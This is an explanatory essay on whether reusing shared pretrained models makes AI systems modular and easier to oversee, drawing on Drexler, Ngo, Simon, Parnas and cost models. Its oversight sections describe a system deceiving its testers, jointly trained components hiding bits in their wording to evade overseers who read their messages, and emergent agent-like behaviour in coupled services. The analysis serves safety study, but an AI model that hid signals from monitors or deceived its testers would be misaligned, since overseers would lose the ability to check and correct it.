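# Shared Pretrained Models and the Economics of Modular AI

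## The question and where it comes from

Modular AI is built from separate components, each with its own job, which people can make, test and replace one at a time. Most AI products today instead start from a pretrained model, a large general-purpose network that somebody has already trained at great expense. Product builders adapt it to a particular use for much less, and many products can use the same model.

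Does the saving from reusing a shared pretrained model push AI toward systems made of separate components? And when a developer makes a product by training a shared model further, can people check and correct that product as they would a system made of components? Some people who work on AI safety hope that advanced AI will consist of components, because components are easier to monitor, and it would help if ordinary cost pressure led developers to build AI that way.

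### Building a legal assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell a legal assistant, a program that searches case law, reads contracts and drafts memos with citations. The program will be built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs by some measure. The company has to decide which weights to train, from what starting point and on what signal.

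A company building a legal assistant could start with random weights and train them only for legal work. This approach, called bespoke training, is poor value for a legal assistant because reading a contract also takes English, some arithmetic and a rough grasp of how businesses work. None of that is specific to law, but the company would have to pay for the model to learn all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A small model trained only on law would be cheaper but less capable.

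The alternative is to let someone else pay for pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, which uses general data and comes before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. The survey describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. A base model is a pretrained model that people use to make other models. Some have only been pretrained, while others have had further general training, for instance in following instructions.

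A company can use such a model without training anything. Harvey, which sells software to law firms, spent years routing customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* (2026). If the results are not good enough, the next step is to fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on data or rewards for a particular use.

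"Full" fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters used it to improve Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose weights anyone can download, at law, tax and journalism. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. They estimate that the whole development, including staff, experts' fees and experiments, cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure they expect to reuse. Even that is far less than the hundreds of millions estimated for a model from scratch, and it is the fairer comparison because both estimates cover much more than a single training run.

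An adapter is a small set of added weights that a builder trains for one use while the base model's weights stay fixed. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* (2026) describes an adapter that Harvey trained for Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Training took two months on about 150 chips and used roughly 1,750 simulated legal tasks. On Harvey's benchmark, the adapted model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3 alone, but the gain was only nine percentage points because the starting rate was low. Harvey could delete the adapter and recover the original Kimi K3. While the adapter runs, however, it alters computation across the whole network, so it is not much like a separate component attached at the edge.

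Fine-tuning and adapters differ in which weights change, while end-to-end training concerns which outputs are scored. The company could train one component to find relevant cases, another to extract clauses and a third to draft, and hold each to its own standard. In end-to-end training, it scores only the final output of the whole system, and no person specifies the intermediate steps. Harvey trained Tenet in roughly this way. Each task gave the model a short request, of the kind a law partner might send, and a file of client documents. The model could then take more than a thousand turns of searching, reading and writing. The reward depended on the finished work, which another model graded against an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria written by experts. A builder can therefore train an adapter end to end, and the adapter's small size doesn't indicate whether anyone specified the intermediate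 steps.

A product usually contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. Harvey has also trained separate models, built on other base models, for merger due diligence, bulk document review and searching a firm's past work. Tenet can call on them as tools or assistants. This arrangement is much closer to what people usually mean by modular.

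### Drexler's forecast

Long before Tenet, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would take this form, with many specialised services composed into larger systems. People writing about the dangers of AI had mostly pictured a single superintelligent agent that learns, plans and acts on the world in pursuit of its goals. Drexler instead proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which each service performs a bounded task. A large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could do whatever the single agent could.

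Drexler based his case on engineering practice, in which people build fairly narrow systems and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would contain components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean. Because structure in practice comes from combining existing parts, he thought it was a mistake to start by imagining one all-competent system and then ask how to divide it. He also listed ways this structure would help people test and constrain AI. He knew critics thought so many separate systems would cost too much to develop, but at that point he answered only that the issue needed a closer look at the development process.

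His discussion of pooled learning gives part of a better answer. A fleet of N self-driving cars that send their experience to one training centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need. If training costs C, each car's share is C/N, and putting the result into another car costs no more than a software download. If C were $300 million, a figure invented for illustration, each car's share would be $300,000 in a fleet of a thousand and $300 in a fleet of a million. Spreading a one-time cost over many uses in this way is called amortization.

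The passage, however, is about agents with similar tasks, such as a million cars running copies of one driver. Different services, such as legal assistance and translation, can share one training cost only if what a model learns for one is useful for the others. Researchers call this transfer learning, and in 2019 Drexler expected it to have limited reach, citing the trouble researchers had getting it to work even across similar games.

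His treatment of end-to-end training relies heavily on that expectation. He accepted that the method tends to produce black boxes, whose inner parts do not correspond to tasks a user would recognise. He also said his forecast would be in trouble if end-to-end training scaled up to systems with extremely broad capabilities and was both efficient in development cost and effective in product quality. Advanced AI might then lack the engineering advantages of systems with distinct components, and its internal functions might not be "identifiable, separable, and subject to intensive training and testing".

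Drexler thought the condition would probably fail. He found it implausible that the best way to get witty conversation and skilful driving was to train a single system on both. He also thought that components that had learned one thing in depth would cope better with the unexpected. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a driving system would benefit from a model of human behaviour that had learned from more than roads. He considered reusing such a component in many settings a powerful form of transfer learning. He added that components could be distinct and still be deeply integrated in their algorithms and internal representations. This is a significant concession, because a deeply integrated component may be hard to test alone.

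### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the report with Drexler several times before publishing a reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He agreed with much of the near-term forecast. He expected AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. But he doubted that separate services would stay competitive.

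He argued that many complex tasks do not split into subtasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built up from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. Writing a memo on a merger is similar, because which clause matters depends on the whole deal, and the lawyer realises what else to look for while drafting.

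Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each module of an advanced AI does and how it connects to the rest. He did not deny that such an AI might have modules, but he thought that systems under this requirement would lose badly to systems whose structure came out of training. End-to-end training was already beating other approaches on the relatively simple tasks of 2019 because, he said, people are not smart enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like. Yet Drexler could not drop the requirement. If a service need not perform a known task, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and describing an AI as a set of services would not be reassuring.

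His other objection was about cost. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also need similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient, especially if the unified system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler's amortization argument was that many cars can share the cost of learning to drive, each bearing 1/N of it. But a legal assistant, a translator and a tutor all need English and general knowledge, and the same arithmetic favours learning those once, in one system.

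The two disagreed less about safety than the tone of their dispute suggests. Ngo thought that if both kinds of superintelligence existed, the one made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But he worried that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could keep up with a unified agent.

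Drexler's report appeared before shared base models became the normal starting point for AI products, and Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, set out to account for them. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but large language models showed that a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complicated to build. He still forecast specialised products, because developers fit general models to particular roles. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he went further and described systems of multiple components as having become dominant.

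Even if that is right, it does not resolve the disagreement with Ngo, because every component in such a system could descend from the same base model. Much of the unification Ngo expected has happened in pretraining, although products show much of the specialisation Drexler expected.

### The argument from cost to oversight

Put Drexler's hopes for components together with the economics of shared models, and the result is an argument that neither he nor Ngo made in quite this form:

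1. The cost of training favours reusing a model over training a new one for each purpose.
2. Reuse means composing systems from separate parts.
3. People can oversee systems of separate parts more easily than undivided ones.
4. Therefore, cost pressure yields systems that people can oversee more easily.

The first premise holds for Thomson Reuters, but the second is doubtful. The company reused Qwen3.5-397B because training from scratch would have been wasteful, then trained all of the model's weights further, so nobody can remove a "law part" from the finished model and test it alone. Harvey's work is more mixed. The adapter can be removed, and the separate models for due diligence and document review are components in much the sense that Drexler meant.

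The argument also depends on "separate parts" meaning the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Tenet has separate parts in one sense, because Moonshot made Kimi K3 and Harvey made the adapter. But this makes Tenet easier to oversee only if the parts are also separate in a stricter sense, meaning that they interact through limited channels that people can inspect. If the meaning shifts between the two premises, all three premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

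## What makes a system modular, and how that helps oversight

Engineers and economists wrote about modularity long before anyone trained a large neural network, but they meant different things by it. Some focused on how people build a system, others on how it runs or how people change it later. An AI product can be modular in one of these senses and not in the others.

### Two watchmakers and a building

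In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had about 1,000 parts. Customers often phoned them while they worked. Tempus assembled each watch in one go, and whenever he put down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it fell to pieces and he had to start again. Hora put ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answered the phone, he lost only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospered while Tempus lost his shop.

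Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 while a watchmaker is adding a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call to finish a watch, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten in a row, which he manages about nine times in ten, but he must do it 111 times per watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, roughly double the right answer, because he counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work when most run to the full ten. The expected number of additions needed to get n in a row is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. That comes to about 2.3 million per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

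Simon used the story to explain that complex things in nature tend to consist of parts within parts because they evolve much faster if there are stable forms along the way. But Hora's advantage comes only while he is making the watch. In the finished watch, the gears of one subassembly may drive those of another as tightly as in any watch Tempus made, and the story doesn't imply that a repairer could test one subassembly while the watch runs.

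For systems already running, Simon had a different idea, called near-decomposability. He illustrated it with a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

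Heat flow in the building can be described by a table of numbers rᵢⱼ, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If the table lists each room's cubicles together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Each room then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only "in an aggregate way", through their average temperatures. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building after the first few hours.

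Overseeing an AI system by watching a few connections instead of every weight depends on the system being nearly decomposable. Simon thought such systems were common in nature but warned that they are very few among all conceivable systems. How many qualify depends on how small ε must be. He also pointed out that physical distance is a poor guide to which parts interact strongly, since nerve cells and telephone wires carry strong influences a long way. To find the modules in a neural network, an engineer would have to measure which parts influence which, and could not rely on a box diagram alone.

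### Deciding who needs to know what

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) examined what happens when programmers change a design decision. His example was a small indexing program that reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

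He divided the program into modules in two ways. The conventional division followed the flowchart, with one module to read the lines, another to make the shifts, a third to alphabetise and a fourth to print. Each module was small and had a well-defined interface, but all of them relied on exactly how the lines were stored in memory. In his alternative, one module stored the lines, and the others could access them only by calling its functions, such as one that returned a given character of a given word in a given line.

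If the programmers later decide to pack the characters into memory differently, or to stop keeping every line in memory at once, they have to change every module under the conventional division but only one under the alternative. Parnas called his principle information hiding. The designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and assign each to one module, so that people working on the other modules do not need to know what was decided.

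The two programs could be identical once assembled, but Parnas still considered them "substantially different" because people use representations other than the runnable one to understand and change a program. Calling a function for every character is slow, so he recommended tools that would merge the modules' code for running, provided that programmers also kept the divided version.

Developers of neural networks seldom have a version divided into parts that they can go back to. They have the training data and the training code, but changing these and retraining is expensive, and nothing confines the effect to one part of the network. For people to repair a trained network one part at a time, the boundaries between parts generally have to exist in the trained network itself.

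Parnas also distinguished hierarchical structure from clean decomposition. In a hierarchical structure, the upper parts of a program depend on the lower ones and never the reverse, so people can cut off the upper parts and "start a new tree on the old trunk". A company does more or less this when it builds a legal assistant on someone else's base model. Parnas concluded that the two properties were both desirable but independent of each other, so many builders may share a base model and still produce systems that nobody can take apart.

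### What it is worth to replace one part at a time

In their book *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then both at Harvard Business School, tried to estimate the financial value of being able to change parts separately. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) gives an example of their method. "Visible" modules embody design rules that the designers of other modules must follow. Decisions inside "hidden" modules do not affect the rest of the system, so their designers can try to improve on an early solution later and keep the old one if the new one turns out worse. In finance, a right to do something without an obligation to do it is called an option.

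To see where the value comes from, suppose a legal assistant has four parts, and a new version of any part makes the product either one point better or one point worse, with equal odds. If the product is undivided, the company must accept or reject all four changes together. The total is +4 with probability 1/16 and +2 with probability 4/16. Otherwise it is zero or worse, and the company keeps the old product. The expected gain is 4 × 1/16 + 2 × 4/16, or 0.75 points. If the parts are separate, the company can keep every improvement and reject every other change, which raises the expected gain to 4 × 1/2, or 2 points.

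More attempts help in both cases. With two attempts at each redesign, the undivided product gains about 1.3 points and the separate parts gain 3. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Baldwin and Clark write Q(k) for the expected best result of k parallel attempts and base their valuations on it. If the gains follow a bell curve and the total spread of outcomes stays the same, dividing a design into N equal and independent parts multiplies the value of a single round of attempts by √N, so four parts double the value and 25 parts multiply it by five.

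Against this gain stand the costs of dividing. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, express the basic decision to split a design into J modules as a payoff:

max{V − (C₁ + … + C_J) − C_s(J), 0}

Here V is the increase in value from the redesign, each C is the cost of developing one module, and C_s(J) is the cost of working out the design rules, which usually rises with the number of modules. Designers must know which decisions depend on which before they can write the rules, and finding out can take a lot of research. A visible module is also expensive to replace, because the other modules have to change with it.

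The example assumed that an improvement to one part is worth the same whatever the other parts do. This assumption matters a great deal for AI, and Ngo's objection to Drexler was largely that it is false. If good searching and good drafting depend on each other, the company cannot score the changes one by one and loses some of the option value. Performance may suffer too. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), writers on product design favour modular structures when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance.

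A company gains nothing just by cutting a job into steps. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, models a factory process in which every step is necessary, so total output equals the capacity of the slowest step. Random variation in any step can then only lower expected output, and adding a step can lower it too, unless managers find and remove the bottlenecks. Variation is valuable in a modular system whose builders can pick the best of several versions of a module. A chain of AI components that must all work looks more like the factory until somebody can test the components and replace the bad ones.

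### Five hard cases

Each of these writers supplies a different sense of the word. A system is modular in production if people make its parts separately, often in different organisations, and Hora's method is a one-man version of this. It is modular in operation if the running parts affect each other only through interfaces, which are agreed and limited channels for exchanging information. Simon's rooms come close to that. It is modular under change if people can alter or replace one part without altering what the others do, as in Parnas's alternative program. (Baldwin and Clark also wrote of modularity "in use", which Gamba and Fusari explain as the customer's freedom to arrange the parts to taste. It is not the same as modularity in operation.)

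Two models share a common base if developers made both from the same pretrained model. No one can infer from this alone how the parts of a product interact, or whether the product has parts at all.

"Without altering what the others do" should mean that the other parts still do their own jobs as well as before, without retraining. For example, if a company installs a better speech recogniser in front of a text model, the text model will receive different words and give different answers, but that shouldn't count against the design.

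The table applies these senses to five systems that people might call modular. One is a mixture-of-experts network, a single network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few experts for each piece of text.

| System | Common base? | Modular in production? | Modular in operation? | Modular under change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser feeding a text model | Not necessarily | Yes, if developers train them separately | Yes, if only the transcript passes between them | Mostly; the text model may have learned the old recogniser's mistakes |
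| Base model with a detachable adapter | Yes, with every other model made from that base | Yes | No; the adapter alters computation throughout the network | Removal is clean, but attachment can affect anything the model does |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | Yes, with the original and its other descendants | Only in stages; two developers train the same weights in turn | No | Only by replacing the whole model |
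| Mixture-of-experts network | The question is about the whole network, not the experts | No; developers usually train experts and router together | Weakly; only a few experts run at a time, but they share one stream of numbers | No; developers have not made the experts interchangeable |
| Two agents exchanging text | Often, but not necessarily | Possibly | Yes, if text is the only channel | Partly; each may depend on the other's habits |

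The speech recogniser, which resembles a component of Drexler's talking car, is the clearest example of modularity because its transcript carries limited information and a person can read it. If the developer instead passes the recogniser's internal numbers to the text model and trains the two together, most of the answers in that row change, even though a diagram of the product would look the same.

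Removing an adapter undoes its changes to a model, but those changes aren't necessarily limited to the task the adapter was trained for. While Harvey's adapter for Kimi K3 is on, it may also affect how the model translates French or responds to a dangerous request, neither of which Harvey had any reason to train. The adapter also works only with the base model Harvey made it for.

A fully fine-tuned model can still work well as a component of a larger system. Tenet can use Harvey's document-review model as a component, regardless of that model's internal structure. Simon noted that the smallest unit depends on the purpose, since some astronomers can treat a whole galaxy as a single unit. Any claim that an AI system is modular therefore has to specify the level. For example, a product built from several models may be modular at the level of whole models even if none of those models is modular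 internally.

The name "mixture of experts" is misleading, because the experts in such a network need not specialise in subjects a person would recognise, such as tax or grammar. In many layers of the network, a router chooses experts afresh for each word or part of a word. The chosen experts add their results to a stream of numbers that later layers use. Developers use this design mainly because running a few experts takes less computation than running the entire network.

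Two agents that exchange text can look separate even when they also share a folder or a memory. The shared storage is another channel between them, and an overseer who reads only their messages will miss it. The agents may also be copies of one model with different instructions, in which case they can be entirely modular in operation and still share every weakness.

### Seven properties an overseer can use

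*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three general purposes for modularising a design: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. Oversight is not among them. If cost pressure makes AI modular, it will be for reasons like these, and any benefit to overseers will be a by-product.

Drexler's report argues that overseers can keep useful control of a system even when they cannot understand the algorithms inside its components. The measures he describes can be summarized as seven properties, which he presented as options for developers without claiming that any of them would be sufficient. The legal assistant with separate components for search, clause extraction and drafting is again a useful example.

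The most familiar property is **separate testing**. An overseer can give the extraction component a thousand contracts whose clauses are already known and find its mistakes without running anything else. Simon illustrates how much work this can save with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Like the click, a component test shows that one part is right while others may still be wrong.

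Drexler adds a reason specific to AI. A function inside a system with its own goals is hard to test because the system might have an incentive to deceive the testers, and a standalone component avoids that ambiguity. All of these benefits require the system to be modular in operation. Testing a component in isolation is informative only if it behaves the same way once installed, so a system lacks this property if a component that passed alone fails on the same kind of input inside the product.

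**Contained change**, or modularity under change, lets an overseer correct the extraction component and then recheck only that component and its connections. If the company repairs extraction and the assistant starts to draft worse memos from the same clauses, the change was not contained. Drexler also wanted components to stay stable between updates. Digital systems can perform a task without learning from it, so a component can stay the same while people use it, and last month's test results still apply until the next update.

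Sometimes a component can't be repaired, or the company no longer trusts its supplier. **Replaceability** means that the company can install a different component for the same job, even one with entirely different internals. Replaceability also depends on modularity under change, and in practice on modularity in production, since another supplier must be able to build to the same interface. An overseer can test for it by swapping in a substitute that does the job well on its own. If the assistant then works only after somebody retrains the other components, the original was not really replaceable. Replaceability also matters for bargaining, because a customer who cannot leave a supplier has little power to insist on a safer component.

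**Withholding information** from a component lets an overseer limit what it can reveal or act on. The drafting component might receive the relevant clauses without the client's name. This requires modularity in operation, so that the name can't reach the component by another route, and the overseer must also know what was in the training data, since the component could have learned the name there. If the component names the client anyway, the overseer knows the name reached it some other way.

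Drexler expected **bounded competence** to take little extra effort, because unneeded abilities cost money and developers who optimise for cost will leave them out. He wrote that a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. An overseer could then rule out whole classes of misuse without understanding the component.

Shared base models reverse the cost argument, because somebody else has already paid for the general abilities and removing them is the extra expense. A clause extractor built from a general model can also write software or answer medical questions, whether or not the product needs it to. Building the parts separately limits their abilities only if each part learns its job from material chosen for that job. An interface can block access to an unwanted ability but doesn't remove it. A tester can check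 whether a component's abilities are limited by trying hard to get it to do things outside its job.

Drexler illustrates **visible exchange** with a system that organises food production. Such a system would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called on a service for synthesising neurotoxins to put in the food, an overseer should get a warning, and could see the problem without knowing how any of the services work. Drexler thought developers could encourage visible exchange by giving a system an efficient outside resource during training. For example, a system that can look up citations has less need to develop an equivalent ability internally, and each lookup leaves a record.

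This property depends on modularity in operation and on an interface that people can read. Where components exchange numbers instead of words, Drexler proposed training another model to extract a given kind of information from them. Success shows that the information is present, while failure is weaker evidence that it is absent. He restricted the method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to defeat inspection. Where components exchange text, a simple check is for the overseer to reword a message without changing its meaning before sending it on. If the receiving component then behaves quite differently, the original wording was probably carrying something that a reader would miss.

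**Independent checks** come last. Examples are a second system that reviews the first one's memos, several systems that compete to write the best one, or a team that tries to make the product fail. Drexler pointed out that all of these depend on real independence. Suppose the drafter gets 10% of citations wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of wrong citations. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's, 1% of all citations are wrong and get through. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes about the law as the drafter, nearly all the drafter's errors may get through.

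Systems can be produced, operated and changed separately without being independent. They must also differ in what they learned, and a common base model matters most here. Drexler cited an argument that several superintelligent agents might be effectively equivalent, partly because they would share knowledge and objectives, and he thought diverse services would avoid this problem. But services made from one base model also share a good deal of knowledge. An overseer can measure the effect by comparing how often the reviewer and drafter fail on the same cases with the rate expected by chance.

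### The boundary argument and its limits

Drexler's most ambitious argument for control is that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from everything the system computes and produces. A clever system can infer some things that nobody told it, but only within bounds. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. A component also cannot pass on information that it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded", so limiting what one component receives limits what others can learn from it.

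Information theory contains a theorem of this shape, the data processing inequality. Write I(X;Y) for the amount that knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose one component extracts a list of clauses from a client's confidential file and passes only that list to a second component, which drafts a memo. However capable the drafting component is, its memo cannot reveal more about the file than the clauses do. This holds even if no one can interpret the drafting component, which makes the argument attractive for opaque systems.

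The argument depends on the word "only". If the drafting component can search the company's records, Z has another route to X. Training is also a route, because a base model has processed an enormous amount of public text, and keeping chemistry out of the prompts does not remove it from the model. For a component built on such a model, the argument works well for a contract signed last week, provided that no later training included it, but badly for anything that was on the public internet before training.

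Even with every route closed, the argument applies only to individual components, while the overseer cares about what the whole system does. Suppose the secret is a single bit. One component holds a bit chosen by coin toss. Another holds the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. An overseer who examines the components separately will learn nothing about the secret, but anyone who compares the two bits can tell what it is.

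Services that are harmless alone can likewise cause problems together. For example, two pricing services might each set a price 5% above the other's latest price. Either is harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but if they respond to each other, the price is more than eleven times its starting level after 50 turns. Drexler conceded that some configurations of stable components could behave in problematic and unexpected ways, and that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He called for more study of the conditions that produce them.

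In defence, he argued that developers can notice which architectures cause trouble and avoid them, and that this is inherently easier than trying to confine a self-modifying agent that may be working against them. That seems right, but it means that component tests cannot replace tests of the whole system. Developers also have a reason to run those tests for a long time, since weak interactions like those in Simon's building take a while to show their effects.

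The remaining difficulty is that interfaces can carry more than their designers intended. Parnas found a mild case in his own program, where the module for circular shifts presented them in a fixed order that the other modules did not need. He classed this as a design error because promising an order ruled out some otherwise good ways to build the program.

Text leaves much more room for hidden signals. A component that can choose between two equally good wordings at 100 points in a memo could hide 100 bits in it, enough to spell out a twenty-letter name, and the memo would still read normally. This can happen without anyone planning it. If developers train two components together and reward only the final result, the training may favour any signal between them that helps, whether or not a person can read it. Hidden signals would defeat an overseer who relies on reading the messages, but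 they could not transmit a fact that the sender never had. Overseers should therefore trust limits on the information a component receives more than logs of its messages.

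## When sharing one trained model costs less than training many

The first premise of the argument from cost to oversight is that training costs favour reuse. This is true only if the shared model has enough uses, because it must be trained before anyone can adapt it, and the savings from a few uses may never cover the cost of training it.

### The break-even point

Let F be the cost of training the shared model, a the cost of adapting it to one use, and b the cost of training a bespoke model that does the same job equally well. For n uses, sharing costs F + na and bespoke training costs nb. If a is less than b, sharing is cheaper once

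n > F/(b − a)

If, hypothetically, F is $300 million, a is $2 million and b is $20 million, each use saves $18 million, and sharing costs less overall from the seventeenth use onwards. A hundred uses cost $500 million with a shared model and $2 billion without one. The average cost per use is F/n + a, which keeps falling as n grows but never drops below a. By 3,000 uses, shared training adds only $100,000 to the cost of each, so anyone who wants to save more has to find a cheaper way to adapt the model.

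Builders can share a model without coordinating. Suppose the model's developer charges each builder a fee p. A builder accepts if p + a is less than b, and the developer recovers its costs if np is at least F. A fee that meets both conditions exists exactly when n is greater than F/(b − a). But if rival developers undercut that fee, the developer can lose money even though sharing costs the least overall.

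Uses differ in how much they gain from sharing a model. A bespoke spam filter costs so little that adapting a shared model for it may never be worthwhile, while a bespoke legal assistant is very expensive. In general, sharing saves money if the savings on all the uses that gain from it total more than F. Most products could share a base model while a few keep their own small ones.

In one hypothetical example from the debate over Drexler's forecast, automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whether the task is translating, stacking boxes or driving. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Both routes cost $1 trillion for one task. For ten tasks, training a separate model for each costs $10 trillion, while adapting the general model costs $1.009 trillion in total.

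In the example, sharing affects the timing of automation as well as its cost. With bespoke training, companies automate a task only if automating it is worth more than $1 trillion, and automation spreads slowly from the most valuable tasks to the rest. With a shared model, once someone has paid the $999 billion, every task worth more than $1 billion becomes worth automating, and many could be automated at once.

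However, the huge saving here follows from the figures chosen. Sharing can save at most 1 − a/b of the bespoke cost, which is 99.9% in this case, no matter how many uses there are. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, the two routes would still cost the same for one task, but sharing would cost $5.5 trillion for ten tasks and the saving could never reach half. With many uses, the ratio of a to b therefore matters more than the size of F. For Thomson Reuters, that ratio is probably a fifth or less, judging by its development costs and the estimated cost of a leading model.

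### Running costs and specialised models

A builder pays a and b once, but pays to run the model on every query. A specialised model can therefore be worth making even if a general one is already available, because a model for a narrow task can be smaller and so need less computing to run. If a specialised model costs S to make and saves s per query, it saves money overall once the number of queries exceeds S/s.

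Suppose a law firm rents a general model that reviews documents for 2 cents a page. A specialised model would cost $90,000 to make and review each page for 0.2 cents. It would save 1.8 cents a page, so it would break even at 5 million pages. The firm would reach that point in five days if it reviewed a million pages a day, but would need almost 14 years at a thousand pages a day.

Mistakes and idle chips can each cancel the saving. If the specialised model makes one more mistake in every thousand pages, and each costs $20 to fix, the extra mistakes cost 2 cents a page, which is more than the firm saves. The firm also pays for a rented chip while it is idle. If the chip costs $2 an hour and only 100 pages arrive in an hour, the firm is back to paying 2 cents a page. The supplier of a general model can keep its chips busy with other customers' work.

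Small models are cheaper to run than large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, puts the delay, energy use and computation involved in serving a model with 7 billion weights at between a tenth and a thirtieth of those for one with 70 to 175 billion. The prices customers pay may differ by a larger or smaller factor.

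For a developer with many customers, running costs are a large part of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users, which is about 40% of the combined amount. At Z.ai, a Chinese developer with far less revenue, the share was about 5% in the first half of that year.

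Running costs also cannot be spread across more users, because each query needs its own computation. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this will be a lasting burden, since much of the recent improvement in models comes from letting them produce longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the newest abilities are expensive to use but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, in April 2025, while a newer one needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

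Falling prices weaken the case for specialised models. Suppose the law firm's saving per page, now s, shrinks fivefold a year, in line with prices. If the firm reviews V pages a year, its total future savings are V × s/ln 5, or about 0.62 Vs, which equals seven and a half months of savings at today's rate. The firm would need to review about 8 million pages a year to recover the $90,000. If it reviews fewer, it would do better to keep renting and wait.

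Part of the measured fall in cost comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may overstate what customers gain. A cheap specialised model may also owe much of its ability to somebody else's expensive training, so builders could still depend on large models even in a market full of small ones.

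### Returns to training once and running many copies

Developers can trade training costs against running costs. By training a small model for longer than they otherwise would, they get one that is cheaper to run at the same quality. Or they can train less and have the model make several attempts at each question. In 2025, Epoch AI built this trade-off into a simple model of what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. If T is the computing spent on training and I the computing spent on running the result, the output f(T, I) might be lines of code of a certain quality. The model makes two assumptions:

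1. Running twice as many copies produces twice the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
2. A developer who divides training by x can keep the same output by multiplying running computation by xᶜ, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

Setting x equal to T in the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). The first assumption then implies that output is proportional to I × Tᶜ.

Doubling both T and I therefore multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer who starts with 10²⁶ operations each for training and running, then doubles both, gets four times the output. If c is 0.5, the developer gets about 2.8 times as much.

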